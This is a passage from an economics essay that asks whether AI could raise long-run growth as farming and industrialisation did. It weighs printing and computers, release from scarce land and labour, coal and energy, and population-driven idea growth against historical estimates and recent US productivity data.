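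An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year for nine years raised output per hour about 14% above what it would otherwise have been. That is the largest effect on national productivity of any technology in this section, but it was a one-time gain. Even if the faster pace had lasted, it would only have matched the growth rate of the postwar decades.

### Why the long-run rate stayed where it was

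Their small share of spending explains well why printing and the telegraph did not change the growth rate, and this explanation needs no special assumptions. It works less well for computers, which firms use in nearly every industry. It also implies that a technology can have a larger effect on growth if its share of spending rises. Spending on books rose as they became cheaper, but from so low a base that this made no difference to growth for generations.

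Information technologies may also raise growth only after a long delay. English productivity began to grow about 150 years after Gutenberg, and the effect of computers took decades to appear in the statistics. Some delay is expected because firms and schools need time to reorganise around a new tool. But if the delay can be any length, this explanation fits every technology that has failed to raise growth. For writing, the delay would have to be about 5,000 years, the time between its invention and industrialisation. Computers did eventually raise growth, but only for about nine years.

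Hanson's own explanation is that these technologies enabled faster growth but were not sufficient for it. Printing provides some direct evidence. Dittmar (2019), in *The Economic Origins of Modern Science*, finds that after printing spread, professors' salaries rose relative to other skilled wages, most of all in the sciences, and universities taught more scientific subjects. Scientific activity and invention grew particularly in cities that had universities and political competition as well as printing. China's history also suggests that printing was not sufficient. Printers there used carved woodblocks by the ninth century and movable type by the eleventh, but industrialization began in Britain. The weakness of Hanson's explanation is that almost any important invention could count as a necessary condition for what came after it.

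Growth might also have slowed without these technologies. Conversable Economist raises this possibility for the United States, where electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet may have been needed just to keep incomes growing at 2% a year. Clark describes a similar effect in farming. Weeds and diseases keep adapting to crops, so a farm that never changes its methods gradually produces less. If this reduced output by 0.4% a year, farmers whose improved methods added 0.4% a year would appear to be making no progress.

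Computers could have mattered a great deal without changing the growth rate if they replaced the fading contribution of earlier inventions. This is hard to prove because nobody can observe an American economy without computers. It also requires a coincidence, since for 150 years new inventions must have arrived at almost exactly the pace needed to replace the fading ones.

The best explanation for why printing did not change the growth rate in its first century is that it was a small share of the economy. For computers, the most plausible explanation is that gains from older technologies were fading. Neither fully resolves the problem for the knowledge account. In Hanson's theory, growth rises when improvements reach more people, and printing and the internet both greatly extended the reach of knowledge. Hanson has not explained, without relying on the known outcome, why farming villages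 and scientific networks changed the growth rate while printing and the internet did not, so his theory gives little help in judging a new technology in advance.

### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

American productivity is a natural place to look for signs that AI is already changing the growth rate. Output per hour outside farming rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). An annualised rate is the growth a full year would bring if the quarter's pace continued, and it varies a lot from quarter to quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the nonfarm rate at 5.2% for the third quarter of 2025, and it fell to 1.8% in the next quarter.

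Yearly figures are much steadier. Productivity rose by 2.1% in 2025, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, which draws on the official release. It rose by 2.1% again in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

Averages over several years depend on the starting date. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, finds productivity growth of 2.7% a year between the start of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and calls this well above trend. Starting in 2023 leaves out a bad year in 2022. The Productivity Institute starts from the end of 2019 and gets 2.0% up to the same quarter. The Bureau has since raised its own average for the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%, mainly because it found that people had worked fewer hours than it first thought, not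 that they had produced more.

The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* links the jump in productivity in late 2025 to heavy business investment in AI. That link is hard to establish because building data centres adds to output and to equipment per worker, even if AI has not improved anyone's methods.

Output per hour is growing at 2.1% a year, faster than in the fifteen years after 2004 but more slowly than in the computer boom. At that rate it doubles in 33 years. These figures show no new growth mode, but they don't rule out a later one, because computers were in use for two decades of slower productivity growth before the boom.

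### Tools that move information and systems that do the work

AI belongs with printing and computers when people use it to find, summarise or translate information. Someone still has to read the result, decide what to do and do it, so the supply of human time limits the benefit. Suppose AI makes people 25% more productive at tasks that account for 10% of spending. By the share rule, the economy gets a one-time productivity gain of about 2.5%.

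A system that does the work itself differs from a tool that helps a person do it, and the difference shows when the amount of the technology doubles while the number of people stays the same. A second copy of an accounting manual adds nothing for a bookkeeper who already owns one, but a second machine that can do a bookkeeper's entire job adds as much as hiring another bookkeeper. Many uses of AI fall between these extremes because a person still has to check or finish the machine's work.

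Under the share rule, a tool with a 2% share of spending that improves by 10% a year adds 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, as Hanson notes in IEEE Spectrum, and much of the rest pays indirectly for earlier labour. If machines did all the work that now earns wages, kept its two-thirds share and improved by 10% a year, they would add almost 7 points.

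Those assumptions are generous. Machines have replaced workers for centuries without any such acceleration. Hanson answers this objection by arguing that past machines took over some tasks and made the remaining human tasks more valuable. When factories began to mass-produce cars in the 1920s, saddle makers lost income, but the people who designed cars earned more. Most of the economy still needed people, so the supply of human labor limited how fast it could grow.

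The two-thirds share might also shrink as machine work became cheaper, depending on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of information work falls to a tenth of its former level relative to everything else. With an elasticity of 0.5, relative spending on it falls to about a third of its former level. With an elasticity of 1.25, relative spending rises by almost 80%, and each further improvement has a larger effect.

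Nordhaus, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), builds a growth model around how far information can replace ordinary inputs. In one simulation, described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Economic growth keeps accelerating even though the pace of innovation never changes, and capital takes a growing share of income.

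Nordhaus derived six testable predictions from the model, and the data then available contradicted four of them. By then, computers had not replaced other inputs on the scale the model requires. If AI does so, owners of machines and software should receive a steadily larger share of national income. A brief rise in productivity like that of 1995 to 2004 would not by itself produce this change.

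## Release from a fixed factor: land then, labour now

Growth may also speed up when an economy stops depending on an input that nobody can increase. On this account, scarce land held back growth for thousands of years until industry freed much of production from it, and AI could similarly free production from its dependence on scarce human labour. This would explain why so many inventions had no effect on the growth rate. Printing and the telegraph did not make land less scarce, and computers still needed people to do most of the work.

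### Farming and the yield of land

An acre of crops feeds more people than an acre of wild land, so farming clearly eased the shortage of land, but it may not have made labour more productive. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers*, Bowles (2011) used records of foragers and of farmers with only hand tools to compare the food energy each obtained per hour of work. He counted the hours farmers spent husking and grinding grain, and allowed for grain lost in storage or kept as seed. Foragers obtained about 1,660 kilocalories an hour and farmers about 1,040, or 63% as much. After he also allowed for the risk of bad harvests and the long wait for a crop, the figure fell to just under 60%.

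The foraging figures come from a small number of cases and vary widely, and recent peoples are imperfect stand-ins for those who lived more than 10,000 years ago. But most of the biases that Bowles identifies favour farming over foraging. The farmers in his data had metal tools and grew crops that people had improved over thousands of years, while recent foragers live on poorer land than many of their ancestors did.

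Foragers could still gain by growing a few crops in place of their least rewarding hunting and gathering. It is harder to explain why whole societies came to live by farming. Bowles suggests that raising children was less of a burden for settled families, so farming populations grew, and larger groups could then push out their neighbours. Farming could spread this way even if it made no one's work easier.

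Climate may explain why farming began when it did. *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001) argues that nobody could have farmed during the last ice age. The climate was dry, the air held little carbon dioxide, which plants need, and temperatures changed sharply within decades. Off the coast of California, water temperatures fluctuated by about 8°C, compared with about 2°C since. The climate has been fairly stable for the past 11,600 years, and Richerson and his co-authors think competition from larger farming groups then made farming unavoidable in the long run.

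A stable climate did more to make farming possible than to cause it. Farming began early in the Near East, but in much of western North America, which resembled it, people kept hunting and gathering until Europeans arrived. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* offers a different climate theory, based on the seasons, to explain where people took up farming and why they consumed less after they did.

Farming did not end the dependence on land. When harvests improved, populations grew until food was scarce again, so a single improvement in yields raised the population only once. Suppose farming had allowed each acre to feed ten times as many people. At the farming era's growth rate of 0.08% a year, the population would have reached the new limit in about 2,900 years, but the era lasted about 10,000 years.

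Farmers must therefore have kept raising yields faster than hunters had improved their methods. Richerson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, in which populations can grow so quickly that the speed of development depends on the speed of innovation, including innovation in how people organise themselves. Hanson's theory that settled communities shared improvements more widely could explain faster innovation, but release from land cannot, because farmers needed land as much as ever.

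### Hansen and Prescott's two technologies

The account fits industry much better. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, model an economy that can produce the same good on farms, which need land, or in factories, which do not. They named the farm technology after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows when incomes rise. If land is fixed, the extra people then drive incomes back down. They named the factory technology after Robert Solow, whose standard growth model leaves out land.

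Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020), in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, applied the model to English history with these values:

farm output = A × capital^0.10 × labour^0.65 × land^0.25

factory output = B × capital^0.35 × labour^0.65

A and B stand for the productivity of each technology. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when its input rises by 1%. If workers and machines both double, factory output doubles too. Farm output rises by only 68% because land is fixed, so output per worker there falls by 16%.

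People start using factories once it costs less to produce a unit of output there than the unit sells for. This happens when

B > (r ÷ 0.35)^0.35 × (w ÷ 0.65)^0.65

where w is the wage and r is the cost of renting a unit of capital. Higher wages or rental costs raise the productivity that a factory needs to break even.

Before the switch, improvements in farming increase the population but leave wages where they were, so the right-hand side of the condition stays roughly constant over the long run. Factory productivity keeps rising and must eventually pass this level, and Hansen and Prescott call the transition inevitable. After that, population growth no longer cancels out the gains from better technology, and living standards begin to rise.

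The industrial revolution is inevitable only because the model assumes that factory technology improves for centuries before anyone uses it. Pezzey, Stern and Lu (2017) drop this assumption. In their model, one sector depends on a fixed supply of wood and another on coal, and inventors choose which sector's technology to improve. An industrial revolution is then possible but not certain.

The size of the acceleration in Hansen and Prescott's model also depends on how fast factory technology is assumed to improve. In the English application, it eventually improves by 27% every 25 years, compared with 0.74% for farm technology in the long run. If factory technology improved as slowly as farm technology, income per person would eventually double only about every 1,500 years. Total output could grow faster, because population growth in the model rises with incomes at first. The model does not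 explain why technology began to improve so much faster.

The English application also doesn't explain the date of the switch, because Hansen and colleagues chose the productivity of factories so that it would come in 1745. They argue that it could not have come much earlier, because farms were so productive in the fifteenth century that factories could not compete. That argument relies on Clark's productivity estimates, which later work has disputed. The simulation is more useful for showing how gradual such a switch can be. Factories employ only 12% of workers in the first 25 years and don't reach 95% until the end of the nineteenth century.

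Some broad facts support the model. Until 1800, English land rents rose and fell with the population, as one would expect if land was scarce. Between 1780 and 1989, Britain's population grew about fivefold, yet output per hour of work rose 22-fold. Hansen and Prescott report that the value of US farmland fell from 88% of a year's national output in 1870 to 9% in 1990. But this figure would also have fallen if people had spent a smaller share of their income on food as they grew richer, and a model with only one good cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

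### English wages and rents

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated how much land mattered in England from 1250 to 1870. Their main data are the size of the population and the real wages (wages adjusted for prices) of unskilled building workers. When land is fixed, a larger population lowers wages, and higher productivity raises them. In the simplest version of their model,

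log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

where α measures how strongly population growth lowers wages. The Black Death, the plague that reached England in 1348, provided a way to estimate α, because it killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages. A comparison of the 1340s with the 1360s gives a value of 0.70, which means that each 1% fall in population raised wages by about 0.7%.

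Once α is known, the remaining changes in wages show how productivity changed. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved England's population and wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown, the same number of people would have earned more. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which suggests that productivity was growing.

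The full model also includes capital and lets population growth respond to wages. Like the 2023 version of the paper, it shows no productivity growth before 1600. Productivity then grows about 2% a decade until 1800, slightly less than in that version, and about 5% a decade from 1810. The date when growth began is uncertain, but 1600 is the most likely decade in every version of the model that the three economists report.

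These results depend on how important land was after 1760, which Bouscasse and his co-authors estimate from rents. In their model, each input has a weight, which is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. In a competitive market,

rent per acre = (land's weight ÷ labour's weight) × total wages ÷ acres

If the weights and the number of acres stay the same, rents must rise in step with total wages. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and wages per worker also rose, so total wages more than tripled. Rents rose only modestly, so land's weight must have fallen relative to labour's. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it fell from 0.54 in 1760 to 0.29 in 1860, and they attribute this mainly to steam engines, which replaced energy from the land with energy from coal.

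Most of the apparent jump in productivity growth disappears once land's weight is allowed to fall. If the weight had stayed at its earlier level, productivity growth would have had to rise from 3% to 16% a decade to explain the data. With a falling weight, it rises only from 2% to 5%, because the economy could absorb more people and machines with a smaller drop in what each one added to output.

The evidence from rents is strong but indirect. Imported food and cotton would also have kept English rents down, by using land in other countries. To that extent, England escaped its own shortage of land without the world becoming less dependent on land. Bouscasse and his co-authors also point out that a simpler model would count the falling importance of land as productivity growth. They identify a specific cause for much of what economists would otherwise leave unexplained.

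### What a larger population does to wages

England's population grew by about 45% between 1750 and 1800. The effect of such an increase on wages depends on the weights of land and capital. If productivity and the return on capital stay the same, the model gives

new wage ÷ old wage = 1.45^(−land's weight ÷ (1 − capital's weight))

The formula includes capital because people build more tools and buildings as the workforce grows, which reduces the fall in wages. The first two rows of the table use the English estimates, and the other two are hypothetical.

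| Case | Land's weight | Capital's weight | Effect of 45% more people on wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| England before 1760 | 0.54 | 0.23 | −23% |
| England in 1860 | 0.29 | 0.35 | −15% |
| Land matters little | 0.05 | 0.35 | −3% |
| Land does not matter | 0 | 0.35 | 0% |

English wages fell only slightly between 1730 and 1800, because rising productivity offset most of the pressure from population growth. This helps explain why workers gained so little from the early decades of industrialisation. A common alternative explanation is that the owners of capital took most of the gains.

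Release from land increased the effect of productivity growth on wages, but could not replace that growth. In a version of the model that lets the number of days worked change, productivity growth of 6% a decade raises wages fourfold in the long run when land's weight is 0.49 and 18-fold when it is 0.22. Without productivity growth, wages settle at the same level in both cases. English productivity had been growing for about two centuries before its growth accelerated in 1810, so something other than release from land must explain how that growth began.

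### Labour as today's fixed factor

In Korinek's comparison of growth modes, labour limits growth today as land did in the farming era. *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that if AI made it possible to accumulate labour, growth would instead be limited by how fast physical capital can reproduce itself.

*Explosive growth from substitution*, a 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, bases this parallel on the English estimates. Between 1600 and 1800, cities and early manufacturing grew, but the shortage of land limited their growth. Steam then let producers replace land quickly, and growth accelerated. The essay compares those two centuries with the period from 1970 to 2022, when the software industry grew but the economy still depended on human labour. In this comparison, AI would now let producers replace labour as steam let them replace land.

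The essay goes too far when it claims that replacing land would have been enough to cause the industrial take-off, even without other productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues credit both release from land and productivity growth, and in their model wages don't keep rising without the latter. The weaker claim, that release from land greatly amplified growth, is well supported and is enough for the comparison with AI.

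### Labour's share in the AI supply chain

The essay proposes testing whether AI is becoming independent of labour by measuring the share of income that goes to workers in the whole AI supply chain. These include people who write applications, design and manufacture chips, build data centres and generate electricity.

Counting only the wages that AI companies pay would understate labour's share of spending on AI, because their suppliers pay wages too. Suppose customers pay $100 for an AI service. Of this, the company pays $10 to its own staff, and its direct and indirect suppliers pay another $40 in wages. Labour's share is then 50%, although the company's own staff receive only 10%.

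Labour's share in the supply chain plays the same role as land's weight in the English estimates. Suppose the number of workers is fixed and the elasticity of substitution between labour and other inputs is one. If labour's share is 50%, doubling all the other inputs raises output by 41%. If the share is 10%, output rises by 87%, so the chain can grow almost as fast as its owners add equipment.

A low share would matter for the whole economy only if AI services also came to make up most of it. If AI needed no labour but accounted for 5% of output, the other 95% would still depend on people.

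The measure describes the present, so nobody needs to predict what AI will be able to do. Researchers could also study each part of the chain separately. But according to *Explosive growth from substitution*, nobody has yet made a serious estimate.

Such an estimate would also be hard to interpret. If a chip designer with few competitors doubles its prices, the share of its income that goes to wages falls sharply, even though it needs as many engineers as before. The share could also rise later, because when the elasticity of substitution is below one, a scarce input takes a larger share of income as other inputs become more plentiful. A low share today therefore would not guarantee that the supply chain could keep growing without more workers. There would be stronger evidence for this if the share stayed low while the chain expanded many times over and profit margins fell.

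The essay's main caution is that labour's economy-wide share of income has hardly fallen in the 2020s. If AI were replacing labour as fast as steam replaced land, this share should be clearly falling.

A slow start would be normal, though. Land's weight in England took a century to fall by almost half, and the value of American farmland fell only from 88% to 78% of national output between 1870 and 1900. Labour's stable share is therefore good evidence that the release from labour has not gone far, but weak evidence about whether it will happen.

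### Differences between land and labour

The most important difference is that labour has far more varied uses than land. Before industry, people used land mainly to grow food, animal feed, fuel and materials for clothing. Coal could replace much of what land supplied because energy from the land was needed throughout the economy. Labour includes nursing, plumbing, teaching, negotiating and running companies, and a machine that can do one of these jobs may be useless for another. General AI systems narrow this difference because one model can do many kinds of office work, but physical jobs also need capable and affordable robots.

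Labour could therefore remain important in several parts of the economy. *Explosive growth from substitution* mentions the AI supply chain, the industries that work alongside AI, and services such as health care, on which people spend more as they become richer. Rising incomes did less to keep land important, since people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they grow richer.

Some customers may also prefer human work for its own sake, as when they pay to hear a live musician. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* accepts that this would slow the fall in labour's share but doubts it would keep the share high. Many other goods may also remain scarce and compete with human services for people's spending. If so, the variety of human work is more likely to delay a release from labour than to prevent it.

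AI equipment also loses value much faster than land, because a field can produce crops for centuries while AI chips lose value as soon as better ones appear. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* argues that rapid progress makes this worse, because investors must earn back their money before their equipment becomes obsolete. An economy that replaces workers with AI must spend part of its output on replacing old equipment, so the stock of machine workers grows more slowly than the amount invested suggests.

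A release from labour could also make land or another natural resource the main constraint again. If AI workers could do everything that human workers do, adding them would affect wages in the same way as adding people. Under the wage formula, a 45% larger workforce would then lower wages by 15% if land and other fixed resources had the weight that land had in England in 1860. If their weight were only 0.05, wages would fall by 3%. Rising productivity could offset either fall, as it did for much of the eighteenth century.

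The farming transition does not fit the parallel, as the essay acknowledges. Farmers still needed land for every additional harvest, and their populations kept growing until land was scarce. Wild food could be treated as the fixed factor instead, because foragers could not plant more of what they gathered and farmers could, but farming would still be limited by land. Release from a fixed factor therefore gives AI one strong precedent, the industrial transition, but does little to explain why growth sped up when people began to farm.

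## New sources of energy

Bouscasse and his co-authors credit steam engines with most of the fall in land's importance in England. Some historians go further and describe the industrial revolution as mainly a change in energy sources. If they are right, AI lacks what drove the industrial acceleration, because it uses energy rather than supplying it.

### Plants and coal

The best-known version of this view comes from the historian E. A. Wrigley. He argued that before industrialization, people lived in an "organic economy" that ran almost entirely on each year's plant growth. Food powered people, fodder powered horses and oxen, and wood supplied heat. Wind and water added little. Plants capture less than 0.5% of the energy in the sunlight that reaches them, so producing more of almost anything took more land. This was true even of metal, because smelters burned charcoal, and making 10,000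 tons of iron used up the wood from 100,000 acres.

Coal also comes from plant growth, but that growth accumulated over geological time, and mining it takes up little land. *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014) cites Wrigley's calculation that replacing the energy in the coal Britain mined in 1800 would have required 15 million acres of woodland, about a quarter of the country's land area.

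Wrigley's figures in VoxEU, an economics website, show how energy use changed in England and Wales.

| Period | Coal, petajoules a year | All other sources | Coal's share | Doubling time of total energy since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 7 | 58 | 11% | – |
| 1700–09 | 84 | 85 | 50% | about 100 years |
| 1750–59 | 141 | 90 | 61% | about 110 years |
| 1800–09 | 409 | 108 | 79% | 43 years |
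| 1850–59 | 1,689 | 146 | 92% | 27 years |

Growth in total energy use sped up sharply after 1750, but coal use per head had been doubling about every 50 years since the sixteenth century. Part of the acceleration came from faster population growth and part from coal's rising share of energy use. Coal's growth barely affected the total when coal supplied a tenth of all energy, but the total grew almost as fast as coal use once coal supplied most of it. Hanson expects a new growth mode to follow this pattern.

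For most of this time, people burned coal only for heat. It could easily replace wood under a salt pan or a dye vat, and *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* finds that coal overtook firewood in the early seventeenth century. Motion still came mostly from muscles until Thomas Newcomen built a practical steam engine in 1712.

Coal for heating seems to have raised population density without starting a new growth mode. Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz (2026), in *Energy Transitions in the Long Run*, studied the population of English counties between 1086 and 1750. They used the Dissolution of the Monasteries, which changed who could profit from coal, to separate coal's effects from those of other local advantages. The switch from wood to coal had made the affected counties about 28% more densely populated by 1750. Spread over the two centuries after the Dissolution, that is only about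 0.1% a year.

### Cheap coal and expensive workers

The economic historian Robert Allen argued that people developed coal-burning machines in Britain because coal was unusually cheap there and labour unusually expensive. Under those conditions, even a very wasteful engine could pay for itself.

Suppose an early engine burns 10 tons of coal a week and does the work of 10 people. Where coal costs 5 shillings a ton and workers earn 8 shillings a week, the engine saves 80 shillings in wages and burns 50 shillings' worth of coal. Where coal costs 15 shillings and workers earn 5, it saves 50 shillings and burns 150 shillings' worth. If engineers then cut its coal use to 3 tons, it saves money in both places, leaving aside the cost of buying it. According to Allen, coal-using machines spread this way from Britain to countries with more expensive coal and lower wages.

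In a related argument, the historian Kenneth Pomeranz noted that China's coal lay in the north, far from its most dynamic regions on the southern coast, whereas British coal was close to cities. He also stressed that Britain used land overseas, for instance to grow its cotton.

Mokyr objects that prices determine the direction of invention but not the amount. Without coal, he thinks, the same inventors would have worked on alternatives to it. Allen's argument is therefore better at explaining why the new machines burned coal, and why Britain had them first, than why people invented so much more than before.

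### Distance to coalfields

Fernihough and O'Rourke tested how much being near coal affected the growth of European cities. They measured the distance from 2,147 cities to the nearest of 124 major coalfields and compared the cities' population growth between 1300 and 1900. Before 1750, cities near coal grew no faster than others. After 1750 they grew faster, though outside the United Kingdom the difference appeared later, as one would expect if coal-using technology spread from Britain.

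Mining companies might have opened coalfields near cities that were already growing, so the two economists repeated the analysis using distance to Carboniferous rocks, the layers in which coal is most common. Nobody could have chosen where those rocks lay. The estimated effect became larger with this measure. The economists also allowed for soil, rivers, coasts and anything that affected a whole country in a given period. They concluded that coal-using technologies accounted for about 60% of the growth of European cities between 1750 and 1900.

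That probably overstates the gain to Europe as a whole because, as with the printing cities, migration may have moved some growth from one city to another.

The result for the years before 1750 matters most for identifying what drove growth. Coal had been under these cities all along, so it was a precondition for growth rather than its cause. The change came when people learned to smelt iron with coke, a purified form of coal, and to turn heat into motion. Fernihough and O'Rourke agree that technological progress was the underlying force.

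### A growth model with energy

Most growth models omit energy, as Pezzey and colleagues point out, partly because rich countries now spend little on it. In *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth*, Stern and Kander (2011) built a model to explain how energy, so cheap today, could once have limited the whole economy. They fitted it to two centuries of Swedish data and counted food and fodder as energy along with fuel.

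They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.64 to 0.69 between energy and the combination of labour and capital. If it is two-thirds, then

growth in output = (s × E^−0.5 + (1 − s) × M^−0.5)^−2

where s is energy's initial share of costs, and E and M are the multiples by which energy and all other inputs grow. Energy made up about half of Swedish costs in 1800 and makes up roughly a tenth today.

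| Change in inputs | Output if energy is half of costs | Output if energy is a tenth of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the energy, other inputs unchanged | 2.3 times | 1.15 times |
| 10 times the other inputs, energy unchanged | 2.3 times | 6.8 times |
| Unlimited energy, other inputs unchanged | 4 times | 1.23 times |

When energy was scarce, more of it could raise output enormously. Today even unlimited energy would at first raise output by less than a quarter, although people would then build more machines to use it.

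Stern and Kander also simulated Swedish history with different factors held at their 1800 levels. If energy use had not grown, income per person in 2000 would have been 42% of its actual level. If people had never learned to get more output from the same energy, it would have been 24%. If energy use, efficiency and fuel quality had all stayed the same, income per person would have fallen to a third of its 1800 level, because the population kept growing. They warn that these scenarios are unrealistic, since population and investment would have responded.

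The model probably attributes too much growth to energy. Its measure of energy efficiency includes new products that use energy more productively (Stern and Kander's examples are steam engines and computers). Much of the growth it attributes to energy therefore comes from invention. In the model, labour also becomes less efficient before 1900, which increases the share of growth attributed to energy.

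Sweden's growth also sped up around 1850, when firewood, food and fodder were still major energy sources. Coal, oil and electricity did not quickly raise the average quality of its energy until after 1900, so a switch to modern fuels cannot explain how the faster growth began. Better stoves and iron smelting may have helped.

### The case against coal

Clark and Jacks (2004), the most thorough sceptics, first asked in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869* whether mining had needed a technological breakthrough. If the cheap seams near the surface had been running out, their owners could have charged mining companies high fees, or waited for the price of coal to rise. In a simulation of that case, fees come to about 42% of the price of coal at the mine, but they averaged only about 10% in more than 200 leases from north-east England. An alliance of coal producers also paid £300 a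 year to keep one colliery closed from 1734 to 1776. Its owners would probably have kept it closed without payment if they had expected their coal to become much more valuable.

Productivity in coal mining rose by only about 0.1% a year, and mining made up 1.6% of the economy. Multiplying the two shows that mining added about 0.002 percentage points a year to national productivity growth. Output from the north-eastern coalfields still grew 12-fold between the 1740s and the 1860s, because demand for coal rose and transport costs and taxes fell.

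Clark and Jacks then imagined an England without coal of its own. If all its coal had come by sea, at the cost of the voyage from Newcastle to London, the extra expense would have been about 3.9% of national income. If there had been no coal anywhere in Europe, the English could have bought timber from the Baltic. Clark and Jacks estimate that this would have cost households 2% of national income by the 1860s, and industry at least another 4%. A loss of 6% equals about 15 years of productivity growth at the pace Clark estimates for the industrial revolution.

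The first estimate is convincing, and it counts against the idea that a country needed its own coal to industrialise. The second is much weaker. By Clark and Jacks's own figures, replacing only the coal that households burned in the 1860s would have meant turning 25 million acres of England, almost all its farmland, into woodland. Households used about a third of the coal, so replacing all of it would have taken roughly 70 million acres, more than the area of Great Britain. Timber prices would surely have risen, as Clark and Jacks partly acknowledge, and they call their conclusion about industry only "an interesting suggestion".

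Coal's small share of costs can also be a sign that it was plentiful. Fernihough and O'Rourke cite an estimate that British cotton mills in 1875–84 burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton. Coal was a minor expense for the mills only because it was so cheap.

The timing of steam is a more serious problem for the energy account. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004) estimates that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830 and that its effect peaked about a century after James Watt's improved engine. The technology reached its potential only with high-pressure steam, after 1850, and even then it added less to yearly growth than computers and communications later did. Steam's effect came late because it was adopted slowly. It supplied 21% of Britain's horsepower in 1800, 47% in 1830 and 90% by 1870, according to Crafts's figures for installed power,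 which Fernihough and O'Rourke reproduce.

### Driver or precondition

English productivity began to grow around 1600, too early for steam to have started it. Coal for heating was spreading at the right time, but by 1750 it had raised population density by only 28%, far too little to account for a new growth mode. Clark and Jacks's evidence on coal rents and the evidence on cities both suggest that accessible coal was a precondition that existed long before people could make full use of it.

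Engines and coke smelting are more plausible drivers, but of the second stage of the acceleration, in the nineteenth century. The 60% estimate for cities, the Swedish simulations and the falling importance of land all support this. Wrigley held a similar view. He called the switch to coal necessary but not sufficient, and complained in VoxEU that historians spent too much effort on how industrial growth began and too little on why it continued when earlier spells of growth had stopped.

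Farming fits the energy account only loosely, although Growiec classes it as an energy revolution too. Farmers still depended on each year's plant growth, so they did not escape the limit Wrigley described.

### AI as a user of energy

If new energy drove the industrial acceleration, AI has no direct counterpart to it. This counts against treating industry as a precedent for AI, but it does not rule out AI speeding up growth. Hanson's argument about small sectors, made in IEEE Spectrum, implies that cheaper energy alone could not start a new growth mode today. The Swedish model supports a similar conclusion, because energy was the scarce input in 1800 and labour is now.

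Allen's argument fits AI better than Wrigley's does. Firms have the most reason to use a costly, imperfect machine where it replaces expensive workers, and the machine becomes profitable in more places as it becomes more efficient. On this argument, cheap computing would play the role that cheap coal played in Britain.

Computing needs a lot of electricity, however. The largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Running at full load for a year, that equipment would use about 30 petajoules, nearly half the energy England and Wales used annually in the 1560s.

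Epoch AI, a research group, also estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If chips became twice as energy-efficient every two years, their electricity use would still grow by almost 80% a year. At that rate, a user that began with 2% of a fixed electricity supply would need all of it in about seven years. Supply is not fixed, but once AI used all the available electricity, AI computing could grow only as fast as power supply and efficiency allowed.

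AI might help to remove this limit. Steam engines did something similar by first pumping water out of mines and later moving coal more cheaply by rail. AI systems could design power stations and grids, and capable robots could help to build them. But a system that works only on a computer would leave most of the construction to people, and power lines and generating equipment would still take time to make and install.

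The price of electricity will be a useful sign of which effect is stronger. When demand for coal rose sharply, its real price at the mines in north-east England increased only moderately, so energy supply did not hold industry back. If electricity prices rise steeply as data centres expand, power supply is already limiting AI.

As a rough guide, the Swedish model implies that if energy starts at a tenth of costs and its supply never grows, a tenfold increase in everything else raises output 6.8-fold. A second tenfold increase raises output only about another fourfold, and by then energy accounts for just over half of all costs, as it did in Sweden in 1800. AI could speed up growth for a while without a new source of energy, but a lasting new growth mode would need either a fast-growing energy supply or continual gains in what each unit of energy can do.

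## More people, more ideas: the feedback AI might restore

A theory based on population applies to both the agricultural and industrial accelerations, whereas reduced dependence on land and new sources of energy mainly help to explain the industrial one. In this theory, more people have more ideas, more ideas raise output, and for most of history higher output fed more people. This feedback loop stopped when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restart it if machines replaced the additional people.

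The theory relies on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Farmers everywhere can use the same plough design, for example, even though they can't all use the same plough. An invention therefore takes no more effort if a million people will use it than if ten will. The economist Michael Kremer built this property into a model of world population over the past million years in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

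### How ideas and population grow together

In the general version of the model, people add to the stock of ideas at the rate

dA/dt = c × A^φ × L^λ

- A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make the economy, and dA/dt is the amount added each year.
- L is the number of people producing ideas. In the simplest case, this is the whole population.
- c is a constant that reflects how inventive each person is.
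- φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If it is positive, old ideas help. If it is negative, ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones.
- λ (lambda) measures the effect of having more people. If it is 1, twice as many people have twice as many ideas. It is lower if they duplicate each other's work and higher if they gain from specialising.

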